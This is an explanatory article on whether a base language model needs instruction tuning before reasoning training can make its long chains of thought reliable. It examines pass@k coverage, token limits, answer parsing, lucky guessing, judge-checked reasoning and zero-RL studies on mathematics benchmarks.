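# Does a language model need instruction tuning before it can reason reliably in long chains of thought?

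## Base models, instruction tuning and reasoning training

Developers first pretrain a large language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), teaching it to predict each one from the text before it. Shorter stages then turn the model into something people can use. Instruction tuning trains it to do what a request asks. Reasoning training, which spread through the industry after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, trains it to work through a hard problem at length before answering. Instruction tuning is the older technique, and many recipes put it first. Developers have also run reasoning training on models that never had instruction tuning, but people interpret the results differently and disagree about whether instruction tuning has to come first.

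### What a base model does with a question

A base model has gone through pretraining but no stage devoted to following instructions. Some developers end pretraining with a phase on selected data, such as mathematics or questions with answers. They call this phase mid-training and still call the result a base model.

Given any text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches its maximum length. The draw is usually random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

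Nothing in this procedure specifically trains a model to answer questions. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", the model produced "The small dog crossed the road." That is a reasonable guess at how a text containing those words might continue, but it is useless as a translation.

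A base model that doesn't follow a request to translate may still be able to translate. People who work with base models write text that the answer would naturally continue, such as "The capital of the United States is", or put a few solved examples before the new problem (few-shot prompting). According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a base model of that name, base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between samples. Yet two recent ones, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base, can solve difficult tasks with no examples in the prompt, although successful samples may be infrequent.

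### What instruction tuning adds

For instruction tuning, developers collect requests paired with good responses and continue training on them. The objective is the one from pretraining, except that only the tokens of the response count. Write $x$ for a request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of its response. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the following sum as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

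$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Training a model in this way to reproduce given responses token by token is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In preference training, which often follows, people rank several responses to the same request, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning makes highly ranked kinds of response more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used both steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

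Instruction tuning changes a model's behaviour in fairly mundane ways. Developers wrap every message in a chat template, a set of marker tokens that show whose turn it is and where each message ends, and the model learns to write its response in the slot meant for it. It also learns to stop, because every training response ends with an end marker, and to stay on the request instead of drifting into other text. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, includes a small exercise that shows these changes. Readers train a base model with one billion parameters on a small set of human-written examples and print its outputs every 50 steps. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

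In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI argued that instruction tuning "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The company reasoned that the procedure had little capacity to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They looked for the smallest change that makes a base model follow instructions, working mainly with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. A language model compared each variant's responses with those of an instruction-tuned version, and a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The unmodified base model won 2.4% of the comparisons. Training it only on good responses, with the instructions removed, raised this to 43.3%. Training it only on solutions to school mathematics problems raised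 it to 23.7%, although the test requests had little to do with mathematics. Training on chess games did not help (2.1%). Hewitt and colleagues also left the base model's parameters unchanged and combined its predictions with three hand-written rules, which slowly raise the probability of ending the text, penalise repetition and shift the probabilities of 15 words. This version won 24.4%.

A base model seems to link requests to fitting responses before any tuning. Hewitt and colleagues found that the base model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the tuned model did (77.4%). But it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either response. These results come from ordinary requests to a 2023 model, and a win rate of 24% is well below parity, so they don't establish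 anything about long reasoning.

If training on mathematics solutions alone produces a fair amount of general instruction following, then a developer who trains a base model on questions paired with reasoning has also partly instruction-tuned it. In this dispute, "without instruction tuning" can then only mean without a separate instruction-tuning stage.

### Long chains of thought, and two ways to train them

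A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer a hard problem immediately, it has only a token or two's worth of computation to find the answer. Writing intermediate steps lets it do more computation first. Researchers first got models to write such steps through chain-of-thought prompting, which puts worked reasoning into the few-shot examples. The model then produced similar steps for the new problem, which raised accuracy on difficult tasks.

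Current reasoning models write much longer chains, often thousands of tokens, that contain more than a sequence of steps. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a long chain-of-thought by its length and two kinds of behaviour: branching and backtracking, where the model tries several paths and returns to an earlier point when one fails, and finding and correcting errors in its own intermediate steps.

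Developers can use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model to imitate reasoning traces, usually from a model that already reasons well. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it can take little compute. The fine-tuning run in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, though it started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

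The alternative is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert and colleagues named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* (2024). For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$, the reward is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In each round of training, the model produces several answers to each of many problems, a program scores them, and an update makes the correct ones more likely. If a problem asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box, and the program gives the reward if the box contains 77. For code, the program runs the solution against a set of tests. This training doesn't require examples of good reasoning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the effect as taking behaviours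 that work only occasionally in the base model and making them robust.

The starting model might matter because if every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the problem gives the update no direction. A correct answer also earns zero if the program cannot find it, so a base model can solve a problem and still lose the reward by leaving out the box or running on into a new problem. Instruction tuning fixes this kind of fault. But the reward depends only on the answer, so unless developers add further terms, a chain that is unreadable or disregards half of the user's request earns as much as a clear one.

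Many developers combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, writes that developers of reasoning models usually train first on a small set of good example traces, called a cold start, and then use reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Other developers skip the supervised stage and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which is called zero RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way.

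### The benchmarks

A few tests carry most of the evidence on long reasoning:

- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 30 problems a year, each of which has a whole number from 000 to 999 as its answer.
- GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics at doctoral level, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.

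AIME scores need careful interpretation because the exam has few problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models on one year's exam may mean very little. Researchers often average over many attempts at each problem, which reduces sampling noise but does not increase the number of problems.

Researchers often use IFEval to measure whether a model follows instructions, which none of these tests does. Its instructions set requirements that a program can check, such as a particular length or format.

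### What "precondition" can mean

Here, "reliable" means correct on most attempts. A model that is far from reliable can still find the answer quite often when given several attempts. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), one of the tested models was 12.0% accurate on AIME 2024, give or take five points. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 51.9% of the problems at least once.

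The word "precondition" is slipperier. People who say that instruction tuning is a precondition for long reasoning can mean any of three things:

1. Necessity: without instruction tuning, developers cannot train reliable long reasoning at all.
2. Cost: they can train it, but they need more data or computation, or the training is less stable.
3. Usability: they can train the reasoning, but people cannot make good use of the resulting model, because it does not keep to what they ask or write in a form they can read.

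A single well-documented base model that reasons reliably after reasoning training, with no instruction tuning beforehand, would refute the necessity claim. Testing the cost claim requires matched comparisons, in which the same reasoning training is applied to a base model and to its instruction-tuned version. Testing the usability claim requires measurements of instruction following and readability, and mathematics scores are nearly irrelevant to it.

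The RLHF Book states that most of the training methods it covers, from collecting preference data to reinforcement learning from human feedback, cannot work without a basic level of instruction following. This is plausible for preference training, since a person learns little from ranking two responses that both miss the question. The claim doesn't directly extend to training with checkable rewards, where a program judges the output and only has to find the answer somewhere in it.

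Yeo and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning is "not strictly necessary" but makes training simpler and more efficient. In their view, base models already have core skills such as branching and checking for errors, but drawing those skills out for complex tasks takes a lot of computation and a carefully designed reward. Their SFT data consisted of chains of thought for mathematics problems, not general instruction data, so the finding supports doing some supervised training first but is weaker evidence for instruction tuning in particular.

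The question matters in practice because it concerns which stage of training sets a model's reasoning ability and which gives developers control over how it reasons. If the necessity claim holds, both depend on instruction tuning, and faults in the instruction data could carry over into the reasoning built on it. If only the usability claim holds, the ability comes from pretraining and reasoning training, and developers can treat control as a separate job with some freedom about when to do it. The answer also affects how to judge a newly released base model. Under the necessity claim, low scores on single attempts at hard problems reflect a real limit, at least until someone instruction-tunes the model. If that claim is false, the same scores could badly understate what a modest amount of reasoning training would bring out.

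## What low accuracy with high best-of-k coverage can show

The usual argument for putting instruction tuning first starts from test results in which a base model gets a hard problem wrong on most attempts but produces a correct answer if researchers let it try often enough. Accuracy and best-of-k coverage together capture this pattern, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Accuracy and coverage

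Accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A researcher could measure coverage by drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem and counting the problems with a success, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew more answers than they needed and estimated coverage on each problem as

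$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of answers drawn for the problem, $c$ is the number of those that are correct, and $k$ is the number of attempts the estimate is for, which can't exceed $n$. $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers out of $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers that are all wrong. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include no correct one. Averaging the formula's value over all problems gives coverage. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, which is accuracy.

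Suppose a model answers a problem 20 times and is right twice. For $k = 5$, the formula gives $1 - 8568/15504$, or about 0.45. Using the observed success rate of 0.1 directly gives $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$, but Chen and colleagues show that this simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average.

Suppose two models are tested on ten problems. Model A has a 0.2 chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Model B has a 0.9 chance on each of four problems and never solves the other six.

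| | Accuracy | Coverage at k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Model A has a 20% chance of solving a given problem on each attempt. It fails 16 times in a row with probability $0.8^{16}$, or about 0.03, so it solves nearly every problem within 16 attempts. Model B has higher accuracy but much lower coverage, because it gains almost nothing from extra attempts. Model B is reliable (right on most attempts) on four problems, while model A is reliable on none.

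To show this, *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. At $\tau = 0.5$, model A scores 0 and model B scores 0.4. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over $\tau$, with weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. For $k = 16$, half of that weight falls below $\tau \approx 0.04$, so pass@16 mostly measures whether a model ever solves a problem.

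To benefit from high coverage, a user also needs a way to pick out the correct answer. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score a model would get if an oracle that knew the tests picked the best of its k answers. One version of Codex, the OpenAI programming model they studied, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one working program for 77.5% of them. When software chose the program with the highest average token log-probability from the 100, without running the tests, the score was only 44.5%.

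Recent base models still show a gap between accuracy and coverage. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports an accuracy of 60.4% and a coverage of 82.9% at $k = 8$ for its model on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. On AIME 2026, the model's coverage with 32 attempts per problem is 96.7%, or 29 of 30 problems.

### The argument for a precondition

The argument from these numbers to instruction tuning runs as follows:

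1. Correct answers appear among a base model's samples, so the ability to solve the problems is present.
2. Single attempts usually fail, so what the model lacks is control: it doesn't dependably use the ability when someone asks.
3. Instruction tuning trains a model to do what a request asks, so it supplies control.
4. Developers therefore have to instruction-tune a base model before it can reason reliably at length.

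Even if all the premises are true, they don't establish that instruction tuning is a precondition for reliable reasoning. They show at most that it is one way to supply control, and a precondition would have to be the only way. The premises are also uncertain, because a model can reach a correct answer by luck without being able to derive it, and single attempts can fail for reasons unrelated to control, such as the test settings.

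Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) nearly make the argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They write that, in practice, a base model often needs fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to "align its output with a proper reasoning distribution". But their example is DeepSeek's cold start for R1, so, like Yeo and colleagues' finding, it isn't evidence that general instruction data in particular is needed.

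### Finishing, giving a readable answer and being right

"Control" is vague, and it helps to say what an attempt needs in order to score. The model has to finish within the token limit, it has to give its answer in a form that the grading program can find, and the answer has to be right. Accuracy on a problem is then a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{finishes}) \times P(\text{readable} \mid \text{finishes}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{finishes and readable}).$$

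Suppose a base model finishes 80% of its attempts, gives a readable answer in 80% of those, and is right in half of the readable answers. Its accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.32$. If instruction tuning raises the first two factors to 0.98 and leaves the third unchanged, accuracy rises by half, to $0.98 \times 0.98 \times 0.5 \approx 0.48$, without any improvement in reasoning.

So the advocate of instruction tuning is right that better control alone can produce a large gain, but the gain is limited by how often the model's finished, readable answers are already right. If this model always finished and formatted its answers properly, it would still be right only half the time. If only 10% of a model's finished, readable answers were right, better control alone could never raise its accuracy above 10%. Whether instruction tuning could make a base model reliable therefore depends on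 this rate, which neither accuracy nor coverage measures.

The example also assumes that the attempts a model newly finishes after training succeed as often as the ones it finished before. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found this assumption too generous because the newly finished problems tend to be harder, which lowers the model's success rate on finished attempts.

### Other explanations for the pattern

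The test itself causes some of the failures that look like missing control. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) ran two small Qwen3.5 models on AIME 2026 in thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before its answer. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the models had accuracies of 10.5% and 16.2%, and coverage at $k = 64$ was 40.0%. With a limit of about 65,000 tokens and no further training, accuracy rose to 75.4% and 84.5%, and coverage to 96.7%. Under the lower limit, between 84% and 90% of their attempts had run out of tokens before reaching an answer. The developer had already taught both models to respond to users and to reason at length, so low accuracy with much higher coverage does not by itself show that a model lacks instruction tuning.

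Yang found much the same on a larger scale. Yang compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts: changes in how often the model finished, changes in how often its finished answers were right, and problems only one of the two models could solve. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Yang then selected problems on which training had improved both finishing and the score at the 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the starting models scored 0.44 on these problems and the trained models scored 0.68, but the starting models reached 0.80 when given 64,000 tokens. On problems selected at the 8,000-token limit, raising the limit to 64,000 improved the starting models' score from 0.38 to 0.59, slightly below the trained models' 0.65.

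Strict answer parsing can have a comparable effect. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared three base models of about 7 billion parameters with four models trained from them by reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. When the outputs were scored with grading programs copied from public code, training appeared to raise accuracy by 22.5 points on average. When the same outputs were scored with Lyu's program, which also accepted answers stated in ordinary text, the gain was 4.0 points. In one example, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put a B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that looked only for boxes marked the base model wrong.

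Overall, a change of format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, and 77% when other language models read the answers instead of Lyu's program. But on free-form mathematics problems, the base models already boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's program could read, and the format gain was close to zero. Format also accounted for almost none of the gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models from a different training recipe. Parsing is therefore a good explanation for some low scores, but probably not for those on MATH-500.

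Sampling temperature also affects the gap. Raising it makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often, so its attempts vary more. This variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. For one of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Researchers who measure both at a high temperature may therefore report a lower accuracy than the model can reach, and a wider gap.

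How much the sampling temperature matters seems to depend on the model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied the temperature between 0 and 1 for nine models with reasoning training and saw accuracy shift by up to 15%. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B barely changed with temperature. But the model solved different hard problems at different temperatures, so combining temperatures increased its coverage. On AIME 2025, 1,024 attempts per problem at one temperature gave a coverage of 60.0%, and pooling attempts from 13 temperatures gave 73.3%.

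Even when the test is fair, a model like model A may just need more training, of whatever kind. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) gave multiple-choice logic questions to three models that were already instruction-tuned. They then fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers to questions it had missed on its direct attempt but solved at least once in eight further tries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 50.3% to 62.6% on one test and from 55.4% to 70.7% on another. Mistral-7B gained about five points on each. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing, and its extra tries had solved only about 2% of the test problems after a first miss. So a gap between accuracy and coverage can remain after instruction tuning, and further training on the task can close part of it.

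Reinforcement learning can also supply control. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL, a model trained with a long run of reinforcement learning, with its starting model. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL is right in 96% of single attempts and the starting model in 12%. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL is right in 28% of single attempts and the starting model in 4%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, ProRL solves 30% of the problems and the starting model 40%. ProRL has become far more reliable, but the range of problems it can ever solve has shrunk a little. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sorts the MATH-500 problems by how often its starting model solved them in 256 responses. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal on problems with a moderately high success rate and hardly at all on those with a rate near zero.

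Yang's comparison supports the same conclusion. For 16 of the 20 models, the token limit in training was loose enough that the starting model already finished at least 93% of its attempts at physics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of finished answers in all 16, by 3.2 points on average. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the gain on any test set. ProRL and the models in Yang's main comparison had earlier training on reasoning traces, so they can't show what reinforcement learning does for a raw base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and found that zero RL also raises accuracy, although the base models overtake the trained ones at large $k$.

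### How guessing inflates coverage

The inference from coverage to ability has a different weakness, which grows with the number of attempts. Someone who guesses at random on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. The chance of at least one hit in 16 attempts is

$$1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99.$$

Blind guessing on four-option questions gives 99% coverage at $k = 16$, so a model can reach that figure without knowing anything. The study by Liu and colleagues has this problem, since eight blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time. They found that the useful training examples turned up in the first few tries, and that those found only by longer search added no net gain. This is roughly what one would expect if many of the late successes were luck.

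AIME looks safer because each answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers. But researchers often sample a thousand times or more, and for uniform guesses at $k = 1{,}024$,

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64.$$

With 1,024 attempts per problem, a random number generator would be expected to "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems in a year's exam, with an accuracy of 0.1%. Language models don't guess uniformly. If a model can narrow an answer down to 100 plausible values without working it out, guessing at random among them will almost certainly produce the right one within 1,024 attempts. If its rough idea of the answer is wrong, it may never produce the right one.

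At smaller $k$, lucky guesses are mostly not a concern. Uniform guessing gives coverage of about 3% at $k = 32$, and even guessing among 100 candidates gives only about 28%. Guessing of this kind can't explain the 96.7% that AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base reaches on AIME 2026 with 32 attempts. Luck is even less of a concern on programming problems, because a random program has almost no chance of passing a set of tests.

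Some correct answers found through repeated sampling are guesses. Wu and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Qwen3-4B on each AIME 2025 problem from 1,024 to 13,312, and correct answers appeared for problems that had none before. They then had GPT-5 compare the reasoning behind these new answers with human solutions, and it rejected all of them.

### Requiring valid reasoning as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of their paper, propose to count an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They call the measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. It uses the same estimator with $c$ replaced by $d$, the number of attempts that meet both conditions:

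$$\text{CoT-Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If a model reaches the right answer in 3 of 1,024 attempts and the reasoning is faulty in all three, pass@1,024 is 1 for that problem and CoT-Pass@1,024 is 0.

Checking so many chains by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge them. The model judged each chain several times, and they reported results under three rules for accepting a chain: at least one approval, a majority of approvals, or unanimous approval. They also checked by hand some of the problems that a model appeared to solve under pass@k but not under the stricter measure, and agreed with the judge's rejections.

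They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by zero RL on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model catches up with and even passes the trained model as $k$ grows. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stays clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The lead is widest on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff. The difference is much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, an easier competition, and the trained model shows no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

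These results weaken the argument for a precondition, because part of the base model's coverage on the hardest problems was not evidence of ability, and because zero RL made the model reason correctly more often without prior instruction tuning. Supervised training also worked. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on chains of thought generated by DAPO-Qwen-32B, it matched that model's accuracy on AIME.

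It may seem odd that a reward for correct answers should improve the reasoning. Wen and colleagues explain it with a short theorem. Let $p$ be the chance that a chain of thought is valid, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after a valid chain, and $\beta$ the chance after an invalid one. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average $\mu$ of its group and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Since $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$, the expected signal for a valid chain is

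$$\frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

and for an invalid chain it is $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$. As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes valid chains more likely and invalid ones less likely. With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the signals are about $+1.46$ and $-0.36$.

The assumption can fail when pretraining has left the model with a false belief that happens to lead to right answers, because training then reinforces the error. Wen and colleagues suspect that something like this caused DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor readability and mixing of languages. They also repeated the DAPO training and examined practice questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. For the median question, only about 70% of those correct answers had valid reasoning. Once every answer in a group is right, they all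 receive the same reward, so training can't correct the remaining faults.

All of this depends on the judge, and Taşaltı and colleagues give good reason to distrust it. They introduced controlled errors into 720 correct solutions by newer models. Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to how often any of three judges approved the solution. When they changed only the final answer, the judge that Wen and colleagues had used still approved 71% of the solutions. These edits were small, and a reader could read some of them as typos, whereas the errors that Wen and colleagues checked by hand were serious. Even so, approval from a judge that misses most wrong final answers is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

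The audit also suggests that the problem is smaller in newer models. For Qwen2.5 models, the generation that Wen and colleagues studied, requiring approved reasoning lowered coverage at $k = 64$ by 19.7 points on average, and four judges agreed on that figure to within about two points. For newer models the drop was 4.1 points, and for the base model Qwen3.5-9B-Base it was zero on all four tests. Faulty judging could explain part of the difference, but the newer models also typically get dozens of their 64 attempts right on the problems they solve, which is too many to come from guessing a number between 0 and 999.

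## What base models do under repeated sampling, prompting and steering

Researchers can test how well a base model reasons without training it further by sampling it hundreds of times, putting solved examples in its prompt, or altering its internal activations while it writes. If the model reasons well under any of these conditions, pretraining had already supplied much of the ability. These tests give weaker evidence about whether the model would reason well on a single ordinary attempt, because each gives it help that a user would not.

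### Where base models overtake their trained versions

In the best-known sampling comparison, Yue and colleagues tested five base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) against versions that other groups had trained from them by zero RL. Most of these versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that trained models on school and competition mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which contained no solved examples, and used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens throughout. They drew 128 answers per problem on most of their six mathematics benchmarks, and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME 2024.

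On single attempts the trained models led, in some cases by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. As $k$ grew, the base models caught up and then passed them, usually once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at $k = 128$. (The SimpleRL-Zoo team's own coverage measurements point the other way.)

The late crossing point matters because the extra problems that the base model covers only at $k = 100$ are mostly ones it solves about once in a hundred tries, which is too rarely to call reliable.

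Yue and colleagues argue that zero RL makes solutions the base model already had more likely, and adds no new ones. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, and all 19 were among the base model's 23. They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{-1/T}.$$

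Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability that the base model gave to the $t$-th token. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the base model predicted every token with certainty. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they looked like text the base model already tends to write. This test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model per problem.

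The claim that base models win on every benchmark at large $k$ is too strong for some of their own results. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

| | Omni-MATH accuracy | Omni-MATH coverage at k = 256 | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 coverage at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
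| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled accuracy on both tests and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 added little accuracy and reduced coverage on Omni-MATH by several points. With six different training algorithms, coverage on MATH-500 was between 96.4% and 97.4%, always slightly above the base model's. So whether the curves cross by $k = 256$ seems to depend on how long training lasts, and probably on how much room for improvement the benchmark leaves.

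Less varied output explains part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

All the mathematics comparisons started from base models. For programming and problems with images, Yue and colleagues used RL versions of models that had already been trained beyond the base stage. They explain that open projects usually do this because zero RL is unstable and less effective in those areas, which gives some support to the cost claim outside mathematics. The crossing appeared in these cases too, so earlier instruction tuning doesn't prevent a model from losing coverage.

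### Are the rare successes real reasoning?

Because a rare success can be a lucky guess, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for problems that the base model seldom solved. The model solved 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one chain was correct. For AIME 2024, they removed questions that the model could occasionally answer without any working. Of the seven remaining problems with success rates below 5%, they set one aside as ambiguous and found a correct chain for five of the other six.

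One of their printed examples shows how hard this kind of checking is. The task is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items, given how many own each item, how many own exactly two and how many own exactly three. Qwen2.5-7B gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error, starts again, reaches an impossible equation and tries a third approach. This gives the right answer, 73, but contains two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

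Yue and colleagues present this example as a correct chain of thought. The final equation has the right form and the model noticed that its earlier attempts had failed, so it wasn't just guessing, but the solution isn't sound. The chain is also short, at roughly a thousand tokens, compared with those that current reasoning models write. The example is decent evidence that a base model can check its work and restart, and weaker evidence that it can carry out a long calculation without slips.

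### A curriculum that raises coverage

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to move the boundary that Yue and colleagues described. They started from the fact that a problem teaches nothing if every sampled answer gets the same reward. For a success chance $p$ and a group of $G$ independent answers, the chance of getting both a right and a wrong answer is

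$$q = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, this is about 8%, so a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts rarely contributes to training.

Their procedure has three steps, which they ran three times for each model:

1. Sample every training problem up to 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. Pick a few dozen problems that the model solves very rarely or not at all, have a stronger model write solutions to them, and fine-tune on those solutions.
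3. Run reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

Coverage at $k = 256$, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

This is less of a contradiction than it sounds. Yue and colleagues had also found that distillation raises coverage. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces stayed well above the base model across their whole coverage curve. Cai and colleagues likewise added solutions from a stronger model, so their gain could come mostly from those solutions. They did not test the solutions without the reinforcement learning, or the curriculum without the solutions.

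The paper also uses "base model" loosely. Of its five starting models, two are instruct models and one is a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The reasoning model scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500 in single attempts, which is implausibly low for such a model. A short token limit or a parsing fault might explain these scores, and some of the reported gain could then come from the model learning to finish its answers.

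Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case of a true base model. It received 80 teacher solutions over the three rounds, and its coverage rose from 40.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 45.6% on AIME 2025. The solutions were not general instruction data, but they did teach the model to check its work midway and to box its answer. In the main results, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 17.7% to 63.9%, but the full curve in the appendix gives 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two. Accuracy on AIME was still 10% or lower, so the model could solve more problems, but not reliably.

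Cai and colleagues point out that 256 failures in a row show only that the chance of success on each attempt is below about 1.2%, at 95% confidence, not that the problem is out of reach. An apparent boundary at $k = 256$ may just be a region where successes are too rare to see.

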